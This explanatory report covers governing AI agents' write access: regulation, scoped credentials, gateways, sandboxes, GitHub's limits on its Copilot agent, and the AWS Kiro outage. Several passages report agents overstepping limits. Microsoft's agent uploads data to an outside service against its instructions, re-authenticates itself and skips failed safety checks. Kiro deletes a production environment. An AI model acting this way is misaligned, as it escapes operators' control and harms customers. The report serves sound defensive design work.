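| Sarbanes-Oxley Act and Securities Exchange Act | Companies with shares listed in the United States | Law |
| Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) | Businesses that store, process or transmit card data | Contract with banks and card networks |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Financial firms and their senior managers | Law and regulators' rules |
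| Australia's Financial Accountability Regime | Banks, insurers and superannuation trustees | Law |
| APRA's standards on operational risk (CPS 230) and information security (CPS 234) | The same Australian firms | Binding standards |
| UK and Australian regulators' statements on AI | Firms they supervise | Guidance on how to meet binding rules |
| NIST's work on agents | Any organization that wants to use it | Voluntary |

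The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's management to assess its internal controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor also examines them. Under the Securities Exchange Act, these controls must give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A general authorization can be a policy, so a listed retailer may let an agent issue small refunds if management has set the terms and the records show that the agent followed them.

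Segregation of duties comes from the COSO framework, which most listed companies use to assess their controls. Neither statute spells it out. Under COSO, management should separate incompatible duties, or choose other controls where separation isn't practical. An agent that prepares accounting entries should therefore not also approve them. If a company lets it do both, management has to show the auditor what other control would catch a false entry.

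The card standard is more specific. Version 4.0.1, published in 2024, limits access to card data to those with a business need and applies least privilege to the accounts that software uses. It also bars merchants from keeping a card's security code after the payment has been authorized, even in encrypted form. If a customer emails a card number and security code to the shop, an agent that copies both into the case notes may put the shop in breach. This action therefore belongs in the forbidden class, even though it is easy to reverse and affects only one record. Changes to live systems that handle card data need documented approval, so an agent's changes to those systems cannot be in the allowed class.

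### Named people in the UK and Australia

Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains that the UK regime makes named individuals responsible for regulated activities and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. The regime doesn't settle whether an agent may issue a refund, but if the agent breaks a rule, the responsible manager may have to explain what steps they took to prevent it. A list of permitted actions with limits that the payment system enforces would be much easier to defend than a line in the model's instructions.

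The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, does not intend to write rules specific to AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The FCA published its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) in November. A firm and its senior managers remain responsible for the firm's regulatory obligations when it uses agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

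The regulator is mainly concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). Firms must identify which of these activities require authorization, meaning the regulator's permission to carry on the business. An action can be forbidden outright because the firm lacks this authorization. If the shop would need authorization to arrange credit for its customers and doesn't have it, its agent may not arrange credit of any amount.

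What counts as reasonable steps is less clear when an agent acts alone. The FCA's board commissioned *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), a review of how AI could change retail finance, which was published in July with recommendations for the regulator. According to Regulation Tomorrow, people generally consider the regime robust where AI supports human decisions, but greater autonomy may make it harder to identify who is responsible and to keep meaningful human control. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that these examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

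In its April letter, the Australian regulator APRA asks for "ownership and accountability across the AI lifecycle" and for human involvement in high-risk decisions. It doesn't define high-risk decisions or explicitly require a named individual for each AI system. Nandakumara's claim to Zorz that regulators expect a named person fits Australia's Financial Accountability Regime better. That law requires firms to register executives who are accountable for areas of the business, such as information technology, though not for AI as such.

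The letter's legal weight is also open to argument. When APRA published it, the regulator said it was not proposing additional requirements at this stage. *Not so fast* (2026), by the law firm HWL Ebsworth, notes that AI has no separate governance requirements and that firms must manage it under existing standards such as CPS 230 and CPS 234. But in *APRA's AI letter* (2026), Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues at the law firm Clayton Utz say they think the letter's expectations go materially beyond the wording of those standards. APRA has said it may take enforcement action where firms fail to control AI risks. A bank would therefore be unwise to treat the letter as optional, even though any penalty would presumably have to rest on the law or the standards.

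### Where NIST's agent standards stand

NIST does not yet have a standard for how firms should classify an agent's actions. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (February 2026) page describes three lines of work: voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support for open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent identity and security. NIST's AI center, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, coordinates the initiative.

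The work closest to write access is the project on agent identity. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a summary of a November conference talk, reports that the concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE is using them to decide whether to build a demonstration or produce something else. NIST followed the concept paper in October with a blog post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

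Also in October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which describes ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. It is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" policies or controls.

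An agent can cause an incident by doing something the firm never thought to forbid. A firm can guard against this by forbidding every action it hasn't listed. The agent will then get stuck more often, and somebody has to decide each time whether to extend the list.

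## How do credentials and sandboxes enforce the decision?

If a shop decides that its support agent may change addresses but not delete orders, it must then enforce that decision. The easiest way is to write the rule into the agent's instructions. Stronger limits, which take more work, include a separate identity for the agent, credentials that cover one task and soon expire, a gateway that checks each call, and an isolated environment with few files and little network access.

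### Why an instruction is not a limit

The model receives the shop's rule as text, along with the worker's request and the customer's email. The rule makes the model less likely to request a forbidden action, but it doesn't stop the harness from carrying one out.

Microsoft ran into this with Azure SRE Agent, a product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (August 2026), two Microsoft engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, describe four early failures, none of which involved an attack on the agent. In one, the agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the picture to a free text-recognition service it found on the public internet. It was a test image, but it could have been customer data. The agent's instructions prohibited the upload, but the network allowed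 it.

Models also tend to use more privileges than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of them chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a more limited one would have been enough.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that training a small model to avoid unnecessary authority cut such errors from 4.56% to 0.79% on tasks it had not seen. The paper recommends using this training alongside permission gates and sandboxes, not instead of them.

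Moving the rule from the instructions into the harness helps only if the agent can't interfere with the harness. Microsoft's first design ran the harness, the agent's own code, its tools and its credentials on one machine. When the agent's access token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, expired during a test, the agent set up a new login, asked a researcher to complete it and saved the new tokens for later. The harness should have controlled what access the agent received. OpenAI likewise warns that isolation depends on the surrounding environment, not the harness alone.

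### One credential from start to finish

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how firms could combine existing standards to identify agents and limit their access. Each agent gets a unique identifier and a credential cryptographically tied to it, so another program can't simply claim to be that agent. Before issuing the credential, the firm can check the agent's software and the machine it runs on.

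Suppose a support worker asks the shop's agent to change the address on order 4127. Under an arrangement like the one that OpenAI and Kasselman and colleagues describe, the process could run as follows:

1. The shop's identity system verifies the worker and the agent, creates a task and issues a task token. The token names both of them and states the purpose, an address change on order 4127.
2. The harness sends the task token to an authorization server, the system that issues access tokens. The server checks the shop's policy and returns a narrower token, which works only at the order system, only for address changes and only for five minutes.
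3. The model requests the address change. The harness attaches the token to the request, so the model never sees it.
4. The order system checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for it. It then checks whether this agent may make this change for this worker, and either writes the new address or refuses.
5. The token expires. If something goes wrong earlier, the shop can revoke it.

A malicious email could still cause the model to enter a wrong address, because the token permits address changes, but the token doesn't permit refunds. Because the model has no access to the token, an email also can't make the model reveal it.

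An access token often covers more than one transaction, and the order system may pass the request on to smaller services, such as one for the warehouse. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token at this point for a transaction token tied to the details of that one change. A thief who finds the transaction token in a log can't use it to alter another order or increase an amount.

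OpenAI points out that stopping a task may leave a valid token behind, and that revoking a token doesn't stop work already underway. Giving tokens a short lifetime limits the damage, but an agent that makes ten changes a second could still make 3,000 before a five-minute token expires. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that systems notify one another when somebody withdraws access, so that the order system can reject the token before it expires.

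They also require the authorization server to turn a click on "approve" in the agent's window into a grant that the target system can verify. The click alone doesn't count as authorization, because the order system would then have to rely on the agent's software to report the approval correctly.

All of this is proposed in a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards, and doesn't show what firms do. By September 2026, Kasselman and colleagues had a working group's backing, and a successor draft had replaced theirs. Several of them work for companies that sell identity systems or agents, including Okta, Ping Identity and OpenAI.

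The draft also leaves out how to turn a request in ordinary language into a list of permissions. In the example, somebody or something had to decide that the task required only address changes.

### A gateway that checks each call

A gateway between the agent and the systems it uses can refuse a call before the call reaches them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a firm can apply least privilege. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the shop.

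| What the firm can limit | At the shop |
|---|---|
| The tools the agent can see | The list has no tool for deleting orders |
| The use of a tool at this step | The agent can't issue refunds during an address change |
| The details of the call | The agent can edit only order 4127, and only its address |
| The data returned to the model | The model sees the order without the card details |
| The authority passed to a sub-agent, a helper to which the agent gives part of the work | A helper that looks up postcodes can't edit orders |

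The details of the call matter most for write access. A token for "address changes" might cover every order in the system, so the shop also needs to check that the order number in the call matches the task.

A gateway can also keep credentials away from the agent. Anthropic documents a setup in which the agent runs in a container, an isolated space on a computer, with no network connection of its own. Its traffic goes through a proxy outside the container, which can restrict destinations, add credentials and log all traffic. Anthropic warns that the agent can still send data to any destination the proxy allows.

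This weakness affected Anthropic's Cowork agent, according to InfoQ (2026). An outside party showed that a user's files could end up in someone else's account at an approved destination. The check passed because the destination was approved. Anthropic changed the proxy so that it also checks whether a request carries the session's own token.

### Restricting files and network

A gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it, so the agent also needs an environment where it can't bypass the gateway. A sandbox provides this environment using the operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). It also blocks commands that try to change files outside the permitted folders, whether by mistake or as part of an attack.

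OpenAI's coding agent Codex has no network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. On a developer's computer, it can usually write only to the current project. This sandbox determines what Codex can do, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask a person.

OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex inside the sandbox. A central network policy allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This is a rare public description of a company's actual settings, though OpenAI also makes the product.

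Sandboxes can also reduce the number of approvals. Wiesen, an engineer on the Codex team, recalls that the Windows version had no sandbox in September 2025, so users had to either approve nearly every command or let Codex run everything without restrictions. Anthropic also argues that a firm can relax its oversight of an agent if it tightly limits what the agent can access, and offers a container in which its coding agent can run without approval for each action.

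Some recent designs put only the agent's commands in the sandbox and leave the part that plans the work outside. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that run every command in a Linux sandbox, which can reach only the folders and network hosts the user allows. Anthropic reached a similar design with Cowork. According to InfoQ, it first ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, then moved the planning loop out to improve reliability and kept the commands inside.

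Forkast, a news site, reports complaints from corporate compliance teams that their usual monitoring software can't track what an agent does inside the sandbox. Firms therefore need logs from the gateway or the sandbox itself.

### What Microsoft changed in Azure SRE Agent

After the early failures, Microsoft rebuilt its agent on the assumption that the agent would eventually do something wrong. Each agent's code and tools now run in their own small virtual machine, separate from the harness. The agent can install software and start programs inside that machine, but it can't change the harness, and the network blocks every destination that Microsoft hasn't allowed. Microsoft chose virtual machines over containers because containers share the core of the host's operating system.

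The virtual machine contains no real credentials for the agent's tools. When the agent uploads code, for example, the upload tool requests a credential as usual but receives a placeholder. A proxy outside the machine checks the request and replaces the placeholder with a short-lived credential. Each placeholder works only once, for a single tool call, destination and operation, so a copy left in a log is useless.

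This doesn't protect secrets that the agent finds in the data it reads. In another early failure, the agent found a customer's credential in a code repository and repeated it in its report. It also stored the credential in its memory, with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is internally testing a filter that removes such secrets before the model sees them.

The agent can read without approval, but it needs a person's approval for every change and can't delete anything. The person's role determines which tools, memory and credentials are available in that session, which is meant to prevent the confused deputy problem. Readers can observe the agent, users can chat with it, operators can manage shared settings, and administrators can approve high-privilege actions.

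An administrator can also lend the agent temporary permissions. According to Microsoft's product documentation, the administrator's name then appears in the result, and the action still fails if the administrator lacks the necessary access. The same principle applies to other companies' clouds. For example, Microsoft says that setting a Google Cloud connection to "Write" in the agent's settings doesn't grant any additional permissions in Google Cloud.

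To get this safety, the team gave up most unattended repairs. Mehta and Agarwal see this as a serious drawback, because a person who approves every meaningful action is still "operating the system one click at a time". The same rule also applies to restarting a disposable test machine and restarting one that customers depend on.

The engineers want to let low-risk changes through automatically, using a separate guard that would score each action by what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current. In one early failure, the agent had to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine, but the logging service failed after the third. The agent went ahead anyway, relying on its memory of an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe. A narrower credential wouldn't have helped, because the agent had permission to shut the machine down. The engineers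 call the guard the least settled part of their design.

Customers may not get all of these protections by default. Microsoft's documentation describes an "Autonomous" mode, in which the agent can act without approval, and says the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool. In October, *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories* (msandbu, 2026) still listed the choice between "Review" and "Autonomous" as part of setup. Approval for every change therefore seems to be Microsoft's current operating rule, not a fixed property of the product. Documentation from June gave unrestricted network access as the default, although Microsoft recommended it only for short-term development and testing. That default may have changed since then.

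msandbu also notes that the agent's sub-agents share its identity. If they use that identity to log in, the target system can't give one of them fewer permissions than another.

Mehta and Agarwal acknowledge that they still find gaps. In one that they recently closed, an action blocked in one tool was still available through another channel. In another, an outside tool could expand what it did after Microsoft had approved it, and the protocol had no way to detect the change. Microsoft's account is good evidence that agents overstep their instructions without an attacker. It provides little evidence of how often the new controls prevent this, because Microsoft doesn't report how often the agent failed before or after the redesign. Microsoft also doesn't report how much the redesign slowed the agent or how much engineering time it took.

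### Can software predict what a task needs?

A firm that issues a credential for each task needs a quick way to decide what the credential should cover. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a small language model that reads the task description and predicts the necessary permissions before the agent starts.

The test used 600 tasks that a language model generated for an invented company with six departments. Each task had a label listing the minimum permissions it required from a set of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Independent experts' labels agreed almost perfectly with the original ones. Noyan, an independent researcher, trained the small model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

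Each of the 15 permissions scored one, two or three points according to its risk, for a total of 31. Noyan then compared several ways of restricting access against an agent that always had all 15.

| Method | Share of the 31 points removed | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits for each department | 27.9% | 2% |
| Predictions for each task | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |
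| Both, plus bans on risky combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

The 84.4% figure overstates the benefit for many firms, because they already limit access by role. Compared with the department limits, predicting permissions for each task removed 78% of the remaining points. The measure also counts needed permissions that were withheld as reductions, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. A more informative result is that the agent kept an average of 4.85 points per task, of which only about half a point was unnecessary.

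The 23% is the more serious problem because these tasks would fail or wait until someone granted more access. Before running the experiments, Noyan decided that a usable system should deny needed permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90, meaning roughly that nine in ten permissions it grants are necessary. No setting met both conditions. At its most permissive setting, the small model still denied a needed permission on 16% of tasks, and its precision fell to 0.83.

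In the main comparison, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, denied needed permissions less often than the small model (11% of tasks versus 21%) but granted unnecessary ones more often (42% versus 23%).

The banned combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests, added nothing while the predictions worked. Noyan tested them as a fallback for when the predictions fail and only department limits remain. In that case, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the access in three departments, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't use both permissions in the banned pair. Checking for banned pairs when permissions are used should let such tasks through, but Noyan hasn't tested this.

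### How far the result carries over to a company

The main finding should hold outside the test, since a single task nearly always needs less access than a whole role. The exact numbers are much less certain. Even if the 100 test tasks were a random sample of a company's work, the true rate of denials could be anywhere from about 16% to 32%.

Real companies also have far more than 15 permissions, and their tasks are often vaguer. An agent told to "sort out this customer's complaint" may not learn that it needs to issue a refund until it has read the case. Noyan scored the predictions without having an agent carry out the tasks, so the test couldn't account for permissions that an agent discovers it needs partway through. The training and test tasks also came from the same six departments, and the model might do worse on tasks from a new department.

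All the tasks were also legitimate. Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can influence the task description can get the model to grant too much. A firm should therefore keep fixed role limits as a backstop, even though they added almost nothing in this test.

Staff would probably accept or reject such a system based on its denials. At a denial rate of 23%, about 230 of a company's 1,000 daily agent tasks would lack a needed permission. Staff might start approving requests for more access without reading them, or give the agent standing access to avoid the interruptions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring the burden on users as well as false denials and prevented attacks. Noyan measured only the denials, but suggests a mode that logs them without blocking anything. A company could use that mode to find its own denial rate before enforcing the limits.

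### Live systems and stray credentials

A sandbox can keep an agent away from systems it doesn't need, but some tasks require the live system. The shop's agent can practice address changes on a copy of the order database, but it has to make the real change in the live one. The shop then depends on the order system's own rules to reject a bad request, and those rules may allow a wrong address that looks valid.

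Even testing can require access beyond the sandbox. O'Shei (2026), in *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution*, notes that much production code depends on databases and internal services. When the agent can't reach them, its tests fail, and developers are tempted to keep adding network exceptions until little isolation remains. This is one engineer's view, not a measurement, but a firm can check for this problem by counting the exceptions in its own sandboxes.

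A narrow credential is also of little use if the agent can reach a broader one, as happened with a stray token at the software company PocketOS. Developers often store keys in their command-line settings, and Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* warns that commands started by an agent can inherit them. The agent can then use the keys without looking for them. A firm that issues narrow credentials therefore has to remove the broad ones from everywhere the agent runs.

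## How may an agent change code and release it?

Code suits AI agents better than most things a company could let them change. Developers keep it in a version control system, which stores every earlier version, so a team can restore one if a change doesn't work. They can also propose a change without putting it into use. For example, a change to a shop's website can wait for a week while customers keep using the old version, whereas a refund leaves the shop's account as soon as an agent issues it.

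Both safeguards have gaps. Going back to the old code doesn't undo what the new code did while it ran. If an agent's change makes the checkout charge for shipping twice, a developer can restore the old version in minutes, but the shop still has to find and refund everyone who ordered in the meantime. An agent with access to the live system can also skip the proposal, as one seems to have done at Amazon in December 2025.

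### From branch to release

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix the double charge. The agent works on a branch, a copy of the code that it can change without affecting the original. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to add its changes to the default branch, the version the team treats as official. The pull request shows every line the agent added or removed.

Opening a pull request usually starts automated tests. Other developers read the change and either approve it or ask for corrections. The team can set the repository, which stores the code and its history, to accept a change only after the tests pass and a certain number of reviewers approve. Somebody then merges the change into the default branch. Deployment puts the new version on the servers that customers use.

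Some firms decide separately whether to deploy merged code. Others deploy automatically after every merge, so an agent that may merge can in effect write to production. A firm therefore needs to know whether merges to a repository deploy automatically before deciding whether an agent may merge there.

The usual place to stop an agent is just before the merge. In the bug-fix example in OpenAI's enterprise guide, the agent stops there, and GitHub stops its own agent at the same point. These are vendors' recommendations and product limits, so they don't show how many firms do the same.

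### GitHub's limits on its own agent

Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub sells Copilot cloud agent, which takes on a task and returns a proposed change. A GitHub guide for companies documents the agent's limits, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* and Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* add details.

| Step | Limit on the agent | Can a company relax it? |
|---|---|---|
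| Branch | It can upload changes only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/", never to the default branch | No, this is built in |
| Pull request | It responds only to people who have write permission themselves | No, this is built in |
| Automated tests | They wait until a person with write access lets them run | Yes, for each repository |
| Review | The person who requested the change can't supply a required approval | Yes, in part, by letting Copilot's own review count |
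| Merge | It can't merge | No, this is built in |
| Deployment | None specific to the agent | The firm's own release process applies |

The agent can access only the repository it is working in, according to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*. An agent fixing the checkout code therefore can't change warehouse software kept in another repository.

The limit on tests matters because running a test can do harm even though it doesn't change the official code. GitHub runs tests through automated workflows, which can hold passwords, access tokens and permission to change the repository. A pull request can alter these workflows. If the agent added a line that sent a deployment key to an outside address, the key would leak as soon as the workflow ran, before anyone had reviewed the change. GitHub therefore advises reviewers to check changes to workflow files especially carefully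 before they let the workflows run.

A company can also keep deployment keys away from the agent by storing them with the secrets for ordinary workflows. GitHub stores these separately from agents' secrets, and the agent can't read them during its sessions. Companies have less central control over the steps that prepare the agent's working environment. These steps use a separate token whose permissions developers can set themselves in a file, so GitHub can only suggest that companies encourage developers to grant the minimum.

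GitHub doesn't count an engineer's approval of a change they told an agent to prepare, so a colleague has to approve it too. This preserves segregation of duties, but only if the repository requires approvals. Otherwise, the engineer can merge the agent's work without anyone else seeing it.

GitHub also recommends protecting the files that configure the agent and its connections to outside tools. A company can name a team that must approve any edit to them. Otherwise, the agent could propose broader instructions or a new tool for itself in a long pull request, and a reviewer focused on the other changes might let it through.

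Automated checks cover part of the review. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the agent scans its new code for security flaws, exposed secrets and unsafe dependencies (outside packages the code relies on), and tries to fix what it finds. In June 2026, GitHub extended these checks to other companies' agents, including Claude and Codex (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*). The checks are good at finding known types of flaws, but they would miss a checkout that charges twice for shipping, because that is not a security flaw. Only a test written for that case or a careful reader would catch it.

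### Letting Copilot approve

GitHub has made two of these limits optional during 2026. In March, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets workflows run without a person's approval. GitHub acknowledged the risk but said that waiting for approval slows down checking the agent's work. The setting is useful because an agent that can see its tests fail can correct itself. It is safest in repositories whose workflows hold no valuable secrets.

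The other change affects who counts as a reviewer. Copilot's code review feature is separate from the agent that writes code. Since late August, it has been able to automatically review pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot cloud agent, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). Five days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option to count Copilot's approval toward the number a repository requires. The option is off by default and still in public preview. If somebody adds code to the pull request after Copilot approves it, the approval lapses, as a person's would.

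The announcement doesn't exclude pull requests from Copilot's own agent. In a repository that requires one approval, a developer could therefore assign a task to the agent, let Copilot approve the resulting code, and merge it without reading it. Only one person would be involved, which GitHub's rule about the requester's approval is meant to prevent.

GitHub's own application card warns that Copilot's review may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and recommends supplementing it with careful human review. Gekker and colleagues' point about shared blind spots also applies here.

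A company can limit the risk by file path. GitHub lets a repository's administrators choose which files Copilot may approve changes to, so the shop could let it approve corrections to help pages but not changes to the checkout. This resembles a standard change in ITIL. A file's location is only a rough guide to risk, though. A one-line edit to a shared settings file can break the checkout too, so the shop would have to keep such files off the list.

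### The Kiro outage at Amazon

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours.

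The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to see and manage their AWS spending. It occurred in one of AWS's two regions (separate groups of data centers) in mainland China. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated the AI tool as an extension of its operator and gave it the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools, and quoted a senior AWS employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

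The report appeared late on February 19, and Amazon answered the next day, according to TechTarget. Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected no other service and prompted no customer inquiries. It also said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

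Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In a statement to CRN (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*), Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said that Kiro requests authorization before it acts, unless the user has configured it otherwise.

Amazon's denials of the second outage differ. On its own site, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But The Decoder reports that Amazon also said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which leaves open the possibility that it affected an internal one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists only the Cost Explorer outage and records both the allegation and Amazon's response.

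The two accounts agree that an AI tool was in use, that an engineer's access was broad enough to take down a service, and that AWS made peer review mandatory only afterwards. They differ on what to call the cause. Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied publicly that Kiro chose to delete the environment. It calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted.

"User error" and "AI" can both explain the deletion, because permissions determine what an agent can do and the model chooses among those actions. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show that an experienced engineer would have chosen to. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

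If Kiro asks for permission by default, then somebody either approved the deletion or had configured the tool not to ask. Amazon hasn't said which, but the senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" suggests that the tool was configured not to ask.

Pull requests probably played no part here, which matters to a company that relies on them. According to the Financial Times, Kiro changed a running environment directly, so a rule about branches or merges could not have stopped it. Such rules protect the repository, but the agent's credential also gave it access to systems outside the repository. Amazon's new safeguard applies to the access itself, which is the right place for it. Amazon hasn't explained whether the colleague approves each change or only the engineer's entry to the system, and how well the safeguard works depends on this.

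### Amazon's later rules

Amazon's online store had several outages in early March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting of four high-severity incidents in one week. In the worst, shoppers couldn't check out, see product prices or view their account information for six hours. An internal document for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents that went back months. Somebody deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

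The newspaper also reported a new review rule. Fortune (2026) describes an email in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the store's technology, reportedly said that more senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Roytburg also reports that Treadwell wrote, in internal documents CNBC obtained, that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the store.

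Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It also says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims. The emails describe plans, so Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, or adopted in another form. The reports are good evidence that managers considered stricter review, but not that Amazon now requires it.

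In the one incident that Amazon connects with AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Removing the agent's write access would not have prevented the error, because a person made the change. A sign-off rule might have helped, but only if the engineer had reported that the change was AI-assisted. Amazon says its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have. The incident needed a limit on that impact, which would work wherever the bad advice came from.

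In October, Amazon published a memo on its revised guideline for the role of software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). Terkowitz explains that the company chose to focus on outcomes because any definition of good AI-powered engineering would soon look "antiquated". He lists code reviews among several throughput measures that some teams have used instead, and calls these measures deeply flawed. This is sensible advice for judging engineers, since a team that counts reviews will get more of them and not necessarily better ones. But it doesn't cover how closely an engineer should read an agent's change or who else must approve it.

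### Does review keep pace?

Agents can write code much faster than people can read it. Suppose the shop's five developers together open ten pull requests a day, and a colleague spends 20 minutes reviewing each one. That is 40 minutes of reviewing a day per developer. If agents raise the total to 40 pull requests a day, each developer has to spend two hours and 40 minutes on reviews. To keep reviewing to 40 minutes a day, they could spend only five minutes on each pull request.

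The most detailed evidence on what happens in practice comes from open-source projects, whose records are public. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) combines an existing collection of pull requests that involved AI agents with pull requests that people submitted to the same projects over the same period. With bots removed, the human-only set contains 174,567 pull requests from 2,134 repositories. The study separates AI-assisted pull requests into those opened by an agent's own account and those opened by a person who had worked with an agent. The table covers merged pull requests. Its averages and some of its percentages combine figures that the study gives for separate groups of contributors.

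| | Opened by an agent | Opened by a person who used an agent | No agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number merged | 4,751 | 19,263 | 140,042 |
| Share of closed pull requests that were merged | 55% | 81% | 83% |
| Average comments | 3.3 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Average reviews | 3.2 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| Average time to merge | 2.4 days | 10 hours | 3.1 days |
| No comment or review from another person | 2% | 79% | 20% |

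People who worked with an agent got their changes merged about seven times faster than people who didn't, usually with no recorded response from a colleague. The gap was widest for contributors who had written none of the project's existing code. Merging their changes took about four hours on average when they used an agent, and 87% of those changes had no comment or review from anyone else. Without an agent, merging took 3.7 days on average, and these contributors received more reviews than established ones did.

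These figures don't show that projects accept AI-written code from strangers with little review. Gao and colleagues didn't compare the types of task, and they suggest that people may use agents mainly for easy fixes, which need less review. They also measured experience by checking who had written each line just before the project's first AI-assisted pull request, so a maintainer who joined a week later would count as an outsider. Many of the four-hour merges may have been such maintainers merging their own work.

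The 2% and the 79% in the first two columns may partly reflect the same behavior under different account names, because the study ignores comments from whoever opened the pull request. A comment from the developer who assigned the task counts as a response from another person if an agent's account opened the pull request, but not if the developer opened it.

Few projects seem to have planned for agents changing and releasing code. Researchers searched contribution guides and similar files for terms related to agents, then read a sample of the matches. Of the 145 repositories in the sample, 19 had guidance on using agents, mostly about disclosure or practical rules for contributions.

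In many projects, agents now review pull requests as well as write them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares pull requests by agents and by people within the same repositories. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, slightly more than for people's. Agents alone did 58% of those reviews, and people alone did 8%. For code written by people, agents alone did 53% of the reviews and people alone did 25%. Together, these figures imply that a person took part in the recorded review of roughly 30% of all agent-written pull requests. The share that a person looked at is probably higher, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

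People also comment differently on agents' pull requests. About 26% of their comments on these were commands to an agent, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people. A reviewer who doesn't understand the code can still move the work along by telling an agent to fix a failing test.

Other research finds that AI-written code takes more reviewing. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' findings, because the analysis covers code that somebody discussed, while most of the changes Gao and colleagues counted received no discussion. Reviewers may skip many AI-assisted changes and spend longer on the rest.

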